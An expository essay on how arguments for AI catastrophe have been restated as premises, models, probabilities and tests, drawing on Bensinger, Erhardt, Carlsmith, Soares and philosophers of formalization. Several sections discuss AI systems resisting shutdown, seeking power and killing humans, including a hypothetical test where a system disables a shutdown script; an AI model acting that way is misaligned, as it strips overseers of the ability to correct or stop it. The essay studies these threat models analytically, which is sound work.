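# Formalizing arguments about AI alignment: when the formal version captures the original and when it is a straw man

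## A philosopher asks for the argument in premises and a conclusion

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Some of its founders believe that the problem is very hard, that developers will build extremely powerful systems before anyone solves it, and that human extinction is the likely result. They made their case mostly in essays, analogies and conversations. Others have since restated parts of it as numbered premises, theorems or tests, and have often found the restated versions inadequate. The people who first made the arguments tend to reply that the restatement is not what they meant. Whether that reply is fair depends on what a formal version must preserve of an informal argument.

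In April 2023 David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, asked on Twitter for a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as a human can, and "ruin" here means that it kills everyone. Chalmers had already analysed a related argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machines more intelligent than humans would go on to create machines more intelligent still. Philosophers usually work from the kind of text he requested in 2023, but he had trouble getting one. Mowshowitz (2023), who shares the fear of extinction, noted the request in *AI #8*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, and called the reasons people gave for having no such text "excuses".

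People made this complaint both before and after Chalmers's request. The economist Robin Hanson wrote one of the closing chapters in the collected version of his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, under the title "What Core Argument?". In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wished that they had done more to spell out and defend their implicit premises.

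Bensinger (2023) answered Chalmers on 7 May 2023 in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which gives five premises and a conclusion, along with a warning about how to read them.

### The people and the terms

Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and started the web forum LessWrong. Rob Bensinger worked at MIRI when he answered Chalmers. Much of the literature consists of forum posts because this group grew up outside the universities. A forum let its members publish half-finished ideas and argue about them the same day, and academics had little to gain professionally from writing careful objections to blog posts. The posts can be hard for newcomers to follow because one often relies on definitions in a dozen others. Many of Bensinger's sources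 for his premises are articles Yudkowsky wrote between 2015 and 2017 for Arbital, an online reference site, and Bensinger describes much of that material as relatively unedited or incomplete. He says MIRI has never written a canonical argument for why early AGI would be very powerful, and he does not think it has written a centralized one for why humanity will fail to respond in time.

In the preamble to Yudkowsky (2022), *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky admits that he had several times failed to write a well-organized list of reasons, because readers have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable and want different points addressed first. He settled for what he calls a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Michael Nielsen, a physicist from outside the field, had similar trouble. He spent months on the question and struggled with the form of a conventional essay or paper before writing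 Nielsen (2023), *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, as an imaginary interview.

That preamble also defines what Yudkowsky means by alignment, which is less demanding than many readers suppose. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out one pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require a proof of safety or a machine that shares human values exactly, and he adds that anyone who reports him as asking for more than this has misread him.

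Three further terms come up throughout the dispute. An *expected utility maximizer* is an agent whose choices can be described as maximizing the probability-weighted average of a numerical score over outcomes. If U(o) is the score of outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given action a, the agent picks the action for which

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

is largest, the sum running over all outcomes. Offered a certain 4 points or a coin flip between 10 and 0, it takes the coin flip, whose expected score is 5. The definition concerns the pattern of choices. It does not require the agent to calculate anything, or to store a table of scores anywhere.

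*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Its best-known statement is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky usually illustrates it with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine could turn the atoms in people's bodies into paperclips, even though it doesn't hate people. Bensinger points out that his argument depends on a stronger claim than Bostrom's general thesis. This *catastrophic* form holds that a wide variety of goals favour killing all humans when there is a reliable way to do so that takes few resources.

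*Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down. If instrumental convergence holds, a system will not have this disposition by default, because being shut down would usually keep it from finishing its task. MIRI looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it, but according to Yudkowsky did not find one.

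### Bensinger's answer

Bensinger begins by saying that people who expect ruin reached that view by updating probabilistically on many lines of evidence, not through "a crisp deductive argument" of the kind Chalmers asked for. He writes that people weigh the evidence differently and find it hard to say accurately which observations influenced them.

The difference matters for anyone who wants to refute the belief. In a probabilistic update, a person starts with some odds and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence, the factor being how much more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone starts at even odds and has five independent considerations, each with a factor of 3. The odds come to 3⁵, or 243 to 1. Show that one consideration is worthless and they drop to 81 to 1, which is still a probability of almost 99 percent. Now take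 a deductive argument that needs all five of its premises. Show that one is false and the argument gives no support to its conclusion at all. (The numbers are invented, and the independence of the five is a large assumption.)

For readers who still want a "pseudo-deductive" version to organize discussion, Bensinger suggests starting from an older list. In *So Far*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks the economist Bryan Caplan which of several numbered statements he denies. The statements cover the independence of intelligence from goals, instrumental convergence and rapid gains in capability, and lead to the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. Lettered points then explain why the problem is hard, mostly through analogies that compare aligning a superhuman AI to launching a rocket, sending a probe to Neptune, and cryptography. Caplan (2016), in a reply also titled *So Far*, agreed that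 AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to know whether he agreed. He assumed that its parts all meant roughly the same thing, but one part says that intelligence can serve any compact goal, while another denies moral internalism, roughly the view that whoever recognizes a moral truth is thereby moved to act on it. A person could accept either part and reject the other.

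Bensinger's own version is tidier. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", by which he means AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. In paraphrase:

1. By strong default, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and do not value human survival as an end.
2. By strong default, they will not value human survival as an end.
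3. By strong default, developers will scale early systems to the point where they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
4. If very probably no breakthrough in alignment or in global coordination comes before the invention of STEM-level AGI, then, given the three defaults, early STEM-level AGI will very probably kill all humans.
5. Very probably no such breakthrough will come in time.

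Therefore early STEM-level AGI will very probably kill all humans. "Early" means within five years of invention, and the AGI counts as invented when a developer correctly recognizes that it can build a working system within a year.

The conclusion follows, but only because the conditional in premise 4 supplies the step. Bensinger notes that a critic could object that three strong defaults may not together be strong enough for "very likely". If each held with probability 0.8 given the ones before it, all three would hold with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. He says he could either switch to a probabilistic argument or stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make the conditional true. The stipulation makes the inference hold by definition, but the whole disagreement is then about the three defaults, and how strong they must be depends on the conclusion they have to support.

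Bensinger also says that he chose some of the wording for the reader's sake. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Bensinger 2023), written for his usual audience, does not discuss "goals" at all. He says there that any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state tends to be dangerous, whatever sort of mind produced it. He brings goals into the structured version mainly because he thinks Chalmers's audience is quite different from his own. By having goals, he means only that the system steers towards outcomes. It need not be conscious, have a single or stable goal, or contain a separate component for the goal. He also chose "human survival" with readers in mind. It matters more to him that such systems would create nothing of value in humanity's place, but he expected ordinary readers to see at once what is wrong with being killed. In a footnote, he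 describes the structured version as his own attempt, which Yudkowsky and others at MIRI would not necessarily endorse.

The numbered form partly did what he wanted, since readers who commented on the post could say where they stopped agreeing. One objected that an AGI would by default be indifferent to humans, and would want to kill them only if it were confident that it could replace everything human industry does to keep it running. The same reader complained that premise 3 conflates the ability to understand one's situation with the ability to exterminate a species, which are very different levels of capability. Others asked whether "STEM-level" meant the level of a typical person, of a top scientist, or of humanity combined. Bensinger replied with several alternative thresholds and conceded that the term has no formal definition.

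### Erhardt's version

Erhardt (2023), *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, appeared five days after Bensinger's post. Jonathan Erhardt had read the Twitter exchange and thought that Chalmers and Yudkowsky had partly talked past each other. Chalmers kept asking how the considerations fitted together, and complained of "no clear central chain of reasoning", but Yudkowsky kept pointing him to lists of considerations.

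Erhardt's own attempt has sixteen numbered statements. He argues that a powerful AI with a utility function (the score U above) will move the world a long way towards whatever that function ranks highest. Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, because resources are limited and maximizing one function uses up what the others would need. Developers will give AIs their utility functions by gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting it in small steps to reduce its errors. Erhardt argues that this method is unreliable by analogy with natural selection, which selected for genetic fitness but produced creatures who want various other things. An unreliable process that selects from mostly hostile functions will most likely produce a hostile one. He warns that not all of these arguments are deductively valid and that the style is not always better than an essay.

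Laying the argument out this way exposes a step that is easy to miss in prose. The inference from "most possible functions are hostile" to "an unreliable process will most likely pick a hostile one" works if the process selects more or less blindly. But a process can also be unreliable because it gets close to its target without hitting it, and then the proportion of hostile functions among all possible ones is weak evidence about the result.

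Erhardt and Bensinger were both sympathetic to the case and tried to write it down in the same month, but their versions also differ in what they assume about AIs. Erhardt's assumes that AIs have utility functions, while Bensinger's assumes only that they steer towards outcomes. Bensinger does support his version with the coherence arguments, which hold that an agent wastes resources if its choices depart from the utility-maximizing pattern. A critic who showed that trained neural networks have no utility functions would defeat Erhardt's argument as written, but would still have to show that Bensinger's fails.

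### The two positions

Those who defend the informal argument hold that formal versions usually test the wrong claim. They have many partly independent reasons for expecting ruin, and could give up any one of them without changing their minds much. A deductive version makes the conclusion depend on every reason, so a critic who refutes one believes he has refuted the whole case. Formalizing the argument also means replacing loose ideas with definite ones, which can add commitments the originator never made, such as a utility function where he had in mind only a system that steers. For general intelligence, nobody has a formal definition to offer, and Bensinger remarks that people who had one could presumably do many things with AI that they cannot do today. Yet general intelligence plainly exists, since human brains got people to the Moon without having evolved under any pressure to do so,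 and it would be foolish to ignore the consequences of automating it just because nobody can define it formally. On this view, anyone who wants to overturn the belief has to address the evidence that produced it, not a summary written to help a philosopher find his bearings.

Critics answer that nobody can check an argument that is never stated exactly. Without premises, a reader cannot tell whether he disagrees about a fact, a definition or an inference, and the author can meet each objection by shifting to a related meaning, perhaps without noticing. For example, "goal" may mean any tendency to steer when the question is whether AIs will have goals, but a single-minded ambition when the question is whether goals are dangerous. Written premises expose the shift because the word has to mean the same thing in both places. An appeal to many lines of evidence should be written out too, since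 a probabilistic update also has parts: a hypothesis, some observations, and an estimate of how strongly each observation favours the hypothesis. Someone who has made the update can write these down, if only roughly, and should say which observations are independent, because five that rest on one shared assumption count for little more than one. This matters more when the stakes are higher, and Bensinger himself says the situation calls for an extraordinary response. Critics also want the arguments for ruin held to the rule that their originator, Yudkowsky, applied to the other side in his 2016 list. There he tells people that nearly all verbal arguments for why AI will turn out fine are wrong, and that they should put theirs in a form crisp enough to "talk math about it".

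## What formalizing an argument does to it

Bensinger and Erhardt both wrote numbered premises because a philosopher had asked for them. Two other formats are common for restating an informal argument exactly. A theorist can define agents and outcomes mathematically and prove a theorem about them. An experimenter can state beforehand what she will measure and which result would count against the claim, then put a real system in a specified situation. These formats keep different parts of an argument, which is easiest to see by restating one sentence in all three. The sentence "an agent with almost any goal will avoid being shut down" is part of the instrumental convergence claim and is short enough to follow word by word.

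### Most of the change comes before the symbols

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that when a formal version of an argument seems to miss the point, the important changes usually came before the mathematics. In *La formalización en la filosofía*, the Spanish translation of a 2000 essay, Hansson (2007) divides formalization into two steps. A philosopher first idealizes ordinary language, keeping the words but giving them tidier meanings, and then translates the tidied sentence into logic or mathematics.

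His example is "Roberta is permitted to enter the building". In everyday speech this means that Roberta may go in or stay out as she likes. Philosophers first rewrite it as "it is permitted that Roberta enters the building", using "permitted" in a sense that also covers cases where she has to go in. They do this because they can define the everyday, two-sided permission in terms of the one-sided kind, but not the other way round. They then turn the rewritten sentence into Pq, where P stands for permission and q for "Roberta enters the building". The first step, which uses no symbols, has already removed the implication that Roberta may stay out.

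Translating an argument into symbols can also introduce errors. "You may have tea or coffee" offers a free choice. Some logicians wrote such offers as P(p or q), where P means "it is permitted that", and added a rule that P(p or q) implies both Pp and Pq. But ordinary logic lets anyone replace a sentence with an equivalent one, and "I go for a walk" is equivalent to "I go for a walk and shoot a policeman, or I go for a walk and do not shoot a policeman". So if I may go for a walk, the rule implies that I may go for a walk and shoot a policeman. This absurdity arises because the notation treats a list of options like any other sentence with the same truth conditions. Hansson suggests attaching the permission to the set of options instead.

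Hansson thinks a model with such a flaw can still be worth using. Any usable model leaves out something relevant, so a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. If the only repair would make the model much more complicated, he thinks it is reasonable to keep using the model and remember where it fails.

### The sentence as numbered premises

A premise version of the shutdown sentence might run like this:

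1. An agent takes whichever available action best serves its goal.
2. For almost any goal, staying in operation serves the goal better than being shut down.
3. Therefore an agent with almost any goal will stay in operation if it can.

This keeps the reason behind the sentence, that a system can't do anything for its goal while it is off. Writing the reason out also exposes an unstated condition, that an agent will act on premise 2 only if it understands what being shut down would do to its plans.

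The best-known version of the wider argument set out as premises includes that condition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, limits its argument to AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Those models are reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans. Carlsmith calls this last property "strategic awareness", and later explained that he designed it to fill the role that the instrumental convergence argument requires.

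Readers may not use a definition even when it is exact. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, says that his idea of a dangerous AI does not quite fit the report's definition, and that he will use his own. For instance, he counts more things as planning than the report does. He thinks any system that can design a working nanomachine is already planning in pursuit of an objective, even if it only produces schematics for people to build. Soares allows that some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith may come from this difference. This is a loss in Hansson's first step, and it happened even though both were trying to understand each other.

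The premise version also repeats the words "almost any" in premise 2 without clarifying or supporting them. A reader who doubts that most goals favour staying on will doubt premise 2 for the same reason.

### The sentence as a model

A small model gives "almost any" a definite meaning. An agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and pick any of k other outcomes. A goal is a list of k + 1 scores, one per outcome. The model draws each score independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes exact ties so improbable that we can ignore them. No outcome has an advantage over any other, so each has a probability of 1/(k + 1) of getting the highest score. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/(k + 1), and

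P(the best outcome requires staying on) = k/(k + 1).

This comes to 75 percent if an agent that stays on has three outcomes available, 90 percent if it has nine, and 99 percent if it has ninety-nine. The shape of the distribution does not matter, as long as it is continuous and the same for every outcome.

The result depends entirely on that proviso. Suppose the model instead draws the scores of the k outcomes from between 0 and 1, and the score of shutdown from between 1 and 2. Then shutdown is best for every goal, however large k is. For a milder change, let the score of shutdown be the highest of m draws, while every other outcome gets one draw. Each of the k + m draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that staying on is best becomes k/(k + m). With k = 3, raising m from 1 to 9 lowers that probability from 75 percent to 25 percent. A developer who rewards a system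 during training for accepting shutdown is trying to bring about a change of this kind, but nothing in the model determines whether the attempt will succeed.

The words "pick any" also assume that the agent can control which outcome follows if it stays on, which the original sentence implied only through the word "agent". Suppose instead that the agent lands on one of the k outcomes at random. It should then compare the score of shutdown with the *average* of the other scores. If the distribution is symmetric, the average is higher exactly half the time, however large k is. More outcomes make staying on attractive only to an agent that can steer towards the ones it likes.

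The model makes "almost any goal" precise by assuming a particular way of drawing goals. It captures much less of "avoid being shut down", because the modelled agent chooses freely between two options and no operator is trying to shut it down. The calculation also ignores how much better the best outcome is. An agent that only slightly prefers staying on will let an operator shut it down if the drawbacks of resisting outweigh that preference. "Avoid" became "prefer" in the first of Hansson's steps, and "almost any" became a probability in the second. Published theorems about power-seeking use richer models but face similar problems. Thorstad raises five challenges to them in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

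### The sentence as a test

Suppose an experimenter tests the sentence by giving an AI system one hundred different tasks on a simulated computer. Partway through each task, the system learns that a script will switch it off before it can finish. The experimenter counts the tasks in which the system disables the script. She announces beforehand that a count of 90 or more will support the sentence and a count of 10 or fewer will be evidence against it.

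In the experiment, "avoid being shut down" is something a real system does or doesn't do, unlike in the premises or the model. But the experiment captures "goal" less well, because the experimenter assigned the hundred tasks, and an assigned task need not be a goal the system has. A system that disables the script may only be following what it took to be its instructions, in which case a high count shows obedience to a badly worded request. The experiment also reduces "almost any" to the hundred tasks she thought of.

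A low count is also ambiguous. Carlsmith, in his replies to Soares, points out that evolution built squirrels that hide nuts for the winter but do not take other actions that might help them survive it. An AI system might plan in the same narrow way and never connect the script with its unfinished task. It would leave the script alone a hundred times out of a hundred, which would tell us little about systems that plan more generally. The experimenter could separately check whether the system understands what the script does. This would improve the test, but she would also have to defend a definition of "understands".

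### The claim that is left over

None of these versions establishes by itself what future AI systems will do. That also takes a *bridging claim*, an unformalized statement of what the formal result implies for real systems. For the numbered premises, the bridging claim is that the systems developers build will be agents with goals, in the sense of premise 1. For the model, it is that training produces goals in roughly the way the model draws scores. For the test, it is that how a present system behaves in a simulation is a guide to what more capable systems will do outside one.

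A theorist can try to formalize the bridging claim too, for example by adding a model of training and proving which goals it tends to produce. She then needs a new bridging claim, that real training resembles the model, and her readers need a reason to believe it. However much she formalizes, the last link between the symbols and the world has to be stated in ordinary language and supported by ordinary evidence.

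Physicists face the same gap between theory and the world, but they can narrow it by measuring things. Hansson thinks philosophers are worse off, because nobody can measure permission or goodness. He compares formal philosophy with medieval physics, whose scholars built formal models of physical phenomena but never used them to predict measurements. Arguments about AI fall between physics and philosophy. Researchers can experiment on current systems, but the argument for ruin concerns more powerful ones, and according to that argument the decisive observation would come too late to be useful. A critic may therefore accept the theorem, or the test result, and still reject the conclusion.

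### Premises with probabilities

A premise version can also carry numbers, so that a reader need not simply accept or reject each step. Carlsmith's report does this. In paraphrase, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties above.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
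4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise after the first is conditional on those before it, so a reader can multiply the six probabilities to get the probability that all six premises are true. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 percent in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Unlike Erhardt, he tried to avoid relying on utility functions.

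Multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain premises quickly produces a small number. Someone who thinks each of the six premises is 80 percent likely, given the earlier ones, is committed to a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, that all six are true. At 50 percent each, the probability is 1 in 64.

Yudkowsky regards this way of reasoning as a trap, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and thought that Trump had at best an even chance of passing each one. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures, Trump's chance should then have been 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent. The mistake was to suppose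 that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have only even chances in the fifth and sixth, though the low starting figure may have been defensible.

The same mistake is possible with Carlsmith's premises, and some invented numbers show how large it can be. Suppose the world is one of two kinds. With probability 0.7 it is a dangerous world, where each premise has a 95 percent chance of being true, and with probability 0.3 it is a safer one, where each has a 45 percent chance. A person who considers any single premise on its own will correctly give it 80 percent, since 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80. But the probability that all six are true is

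0.7 × 0.95⁶ + 0.3 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.52,

which is twice the 26 percent that he gets by multiplying his six answers. Each premise that turns out true is evidence that the world is of the dangerous kind. Once five have come true, the probability of the sixth is about 94 percent, and that is the number that belongs in the last place of the product. Arbital's explanation of why people get this wrong is that imagining a surprise moves them much less than living through it does.

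The product also leaves out other routes to the same conclusion. In Silver's case there was no contested convention, so Trump never had to pass the sixth stage. If there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe even when at least one of the six premises is false, the 26 percent becomes 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.10, or about 33 percent. For this reason the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, described Carlsmith's 5 percent as a lower bound.

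### Soares against Carlsmith

Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought it was far higher. Using a three-step version of the argument from the report's appendix, he gave the steps probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He suspected that the report's low number came mostly from its format. He argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain pick probabilities near 50 percent, which pushes the estimate for an argument with n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them.

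Soares reversed the argument to show that the format could work in either direction. In his version, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, *and* researchers take it seriously in a competent way. Someone "virtuously uncertain" might give these conditions 50, 75 and 60 percent, which makes the chance of survival 22.5 percent, so the same modesty about each step now leads to a forecast of probable doom. Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three, which is the same point about alternative routes, used this time against a pessimistic conclusion.

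Soares also tried the experiment on himself, putting quick numbers on the six-step version. He got 69 percent, where the three-step version had given him 77. The two should agree, so the extra steps seem to have lowered his estimate by eight points, and he took this as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either. This is one person's off-the-cuff estimate, but it suggests that the format explains little of the gap between him and Carlsmith, who got about 5 percent from the same six premises.

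Carlsmith's main defence was that some arguments do have many independent parts. If someone predicts that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, you ought to multiply the probabilities. An argument should be divided into parts that are actually independent, and if a common cause would make several premises true or false together, the author should find it and make it a premise. Carlsmith looked for such causes in his own argument and proposed a few, including a very fast increase in AI capabilities and general incompetence in how civilization responds. But he could not see why the difficulty of alignment should depend much on when powerful AI arrives or how well institutions respond to it. The best link he could find was that all three would look worse if Yudkowsky were right about things in general.

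The arithmetic supports Carlsmith on the narrower question of whether the format itself is at fault. For any three claims whatever,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the upright bar means "given", and the same holds for six. This is a theorem of probability, so multiplying cannot introduce an error that was not already in the estimates. Forgetting to condition on the earlier steps is a careless estimate, and so is choosing a number because it sounds modest. Treating the product as the whole probability, when other routes exist, is a misreading of what it measures. Yudkowsky concludes that people make these errors so reliably that they should give up the method. "It's a doomed methodology", he writes. But someone who gives a single overall number has to weigh the same dependencies in his head, and nobody else can see where he went wrong.

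When the steps are written out, people can object to specific ones. Soares objected to premises 4 and 5 because he thought that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. If he is right, premise 5 is very likely if premise 4 is true. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking of revising his probability for premise 5 for that reason.

The format is less suited to a case like Bensinger's, which is built from many separate reasons. Another reason to expect ruin makes ruin more probable, but adding that reason as a premise can only lower the product of the premises' probabilities or leave it unchanged.

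## When a formal version captures an informal idea

A formal version always differs from its original, so a critic who uses it to judge the original has to show that the differences do not matter. Philosophers and logicians have worked on this problem since the 1930s, mostly for single concepts such as truth, probability and computability. Their results apply to whole arguments too, but a formal version of an argument must also preserve each concept's role in the reasoning.

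### Carnap's four requirements

The best-known account comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He used the term *explication* for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that can serve the same purposes. Carnap begins informally, by giving examples of what the inexact concept does and does not cover. When he did this for probability, he found that the word stood for two concepts, one concerning how often something happens and the other how strongly the evidence supports a claim (De Benedetto 2023, *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology*).

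In 1950 Carnap listed four requirements for the new concept. One of his examples, replacing "warmer" with "temperature", meets them all. The new concept must be *similar* enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. When one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is usually higher. The new concept must also be *exact*, with explicit rules for its use, which thermometers make possible for temperature. It must be *fruitful*, which for Carnap means that it helps scientists state many general laws or theorems. The gas laws, for example, use temperature rather than "warmer". It should also be as *simple* as the other requirements allow.

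Carnap cared more about fruitfulness than about similarity. He thought the zoologists' concept of a fish did not even roughly coincide with the everyday one, but approved of it because zoologists could state more laws with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example, the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet". A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto fails to meet these conditions.

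### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who studied how people ordinarily use words, objected in 1963 that explication cannot solve typical philosophical problems. He argued that those problems come from everyday concepts, and that answering them with the rules for a scientific concept is only "to change the subject". He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

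In *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Pinder (2018) finds a careful argument behind Strawson's critique, which readers often treat as a slogan. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so apparently the plate is neither. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with "temperature", the puzzle disappears. A thermometer reading need not match anyone's sensations, so at least one of them is mistaken about it. But we still don't know which step in the original reasoning was wrong, or why it looked right.

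Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. On this view, a formal concept is a tool for a particular task, and its only purpose is to replace the old concept for that task. Patrick Maher defends explication but thinks the comparison fails, because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the ordinary concept.

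Carnap's defence therefore covers some uses of formalization better than others. A researcher who wants to build a controllable AI system may replace "goal" with any concept that helps her build one. But a critic who formalizes someone else's argument and then declares the argument unsound means his verdict to apply to the original. If the originator complains that the critic has changed the subject, the critic can't reply that replacement was the aim.

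He may still be able to show that it does. Maher describes three ways an exact version can teach us about an inexact one. Writing it often reveals that the original was ambiguous. If the exact concept has matched the old one in other cases, that is some reason to expect it to match in this one. And one can translate the formal proof back into ordinary words to see whether it is still convincing. For example, Maher examined the claim that seeing something that is both F and G confirms the law "all F are G". To use his formal concept of confirmation, he had to specify the background evidence, and he proved that the claim is false when there is none. He then restated the proof in ordinary terms.

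As Pinder points out, this method requires keeping both concepts in use, because someone who has given up the old one can't compare the new one with it. The translation back is especially helpful in a dispute, because the person who made the original argument can read it and say which line they reject.

### The paradox of adequate formalization

Carnap's requirements can also conflict with each other. Dutilh Novaes, in *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization*, notes that a formal version is more fruitful if it reveals something about the concept that was not already visible. To do that, it has to differ from the original, but the more it differs, the more a reader may doubt that the discovery concerns the original at all. She and a co-author later named this difficulty the "paradox of adequate formalization".

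Carnap accepts the mismatch and judges the new concept mainly by its results. That is reasonable for a tool, but a tool can succeed without capturing the informal idea. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. In a typical study, counsellors predicted first-year students' grades after interviewing each student for forty-five minutes and seeing their school grades, several aptitude test scores and a personal statement. A formula that predicted the same grades from only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. The formula's accuracy does not show which of the counsellors' reasons were bad.

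Greater exactness can also exclude whole kinds of argument. The debates in Plato's Academy included arguments from analogy and from example. Aristotle excluded these when he defined a deduction as an argument whose conclusion follows by necessity, and his formal system covered an even smaller class of arguments. Turning one of Yudkowsky's essays into a deduction similarly excludes arguments from analogy, which make up much of the support he offers.

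### Deciding beforehand what to preserve

One safeguard is to state in advance what a formal version has to preserve. The logician Alfred Tarski did this in the 1930s, when he set what he called conditions of *material adequacy*. He required a definition of truth to imply every sentence of the form "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". He had already limited his definition to the truth of sentences, so its failure to cover "a true friend" is no objection. Tarski's definition meets his own condition. Dutilh Novaes does not think this makes the condition ad hoc, because it states the core of the informal concept and could guide the construction of the formal one.

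John Etchemendy argued in 1990 that Tarski's account of logical consequence fails to capture the intuitive notion, but he did not say exactly what that notion is. This slowed the later debate, because nobody could tell what a better account would have to match.

W. V. Quine asked only that the new concept serve the purposes people need the old one for. His example is the ordered pair (x, y), in which the order matters. The one essential requirement is that if (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w. The set {{x}, {x, y}} meets this requirement, as do other sets. If we define the pair as this set, then {x} is a member of (x, y). That membership comes from the choice of definition, and it is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions about ordered pairs from it.

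A formalization of a whole argument would naturally preserve the inferences people accept. Peregrin and Svoboda (2013), in *Criteria for logical formalization*, prefer criteria based on these inferences to criteria based on when a formula is true. By their criteria, a formula is a bad rendering of a sentence if logic permits an inference from it that people reject for the sentence. It is a better rendering the more of the accepted inferences it makes valid. Hansson's examples show both faults, since his "tea or coffee" rule allowed an inference that nobody accepts and the one-sided "permitted" blocked one that ordinary speakers make.

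Peregrin and Svoboda describe finding a good formalization as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, an idea they take from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The logician adjusts the formula to fit the inferences that people accept, but may also persuade people to give up an inference if keeping it would require changing a formula that works well elsewhere. Someone whose argument has been formalized may therefore be right to say "that is not what I meant" and still have a reason to change the argument.

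### How logicians agreed on computability

The best example is the computable function. Informally, a function on the whole numbers is computable if someone can find its value for any input by following fixed rules step by step, without insight. Long multiplication is one such method. By the 1930s logicians suspected that some problems have no such method. They needed an exact definition to prove this, because the proof has to cover every possible method, whereas showing that a method exists takes only one example.

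The *primitive recursive* functions were an obvious candidate for a formal definition of "calculable", but the class is too narrow. It contains the functions that one can build up from counting by substitution and by loops whose length is known before they start, including addition, multiplication, powers and nearly every other function in ordinary arithmetic. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that grows too fast to belong to this class, though anyone can calculate it step by step, given enough time.

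In 1933–34, Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, proposed that the computable functions are exactly those in a wider class, the functions definable in his λ-calculus. In this notation, calculating means substituting expressions into one another. According to the University of Helsinki's *Computability Course Lecture 1*, every function that appeared to be computable proved to be λ-definable, though showing this took much work.

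Church's student Stephen Kleene tried to refute the proposal. Suppose someone could list all the λ-definable functions as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The function

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

differs from each function on the list, because it differs from fₙ at the input n. Yet anyone with the list could calculate it, so it would be computable without being λ-definable. Kleene soon saw the flaw. No step-by-step method can produce the list, because no such method can tell which expressions define a function with a value for every input. He became a supporter of the proposal overnight.

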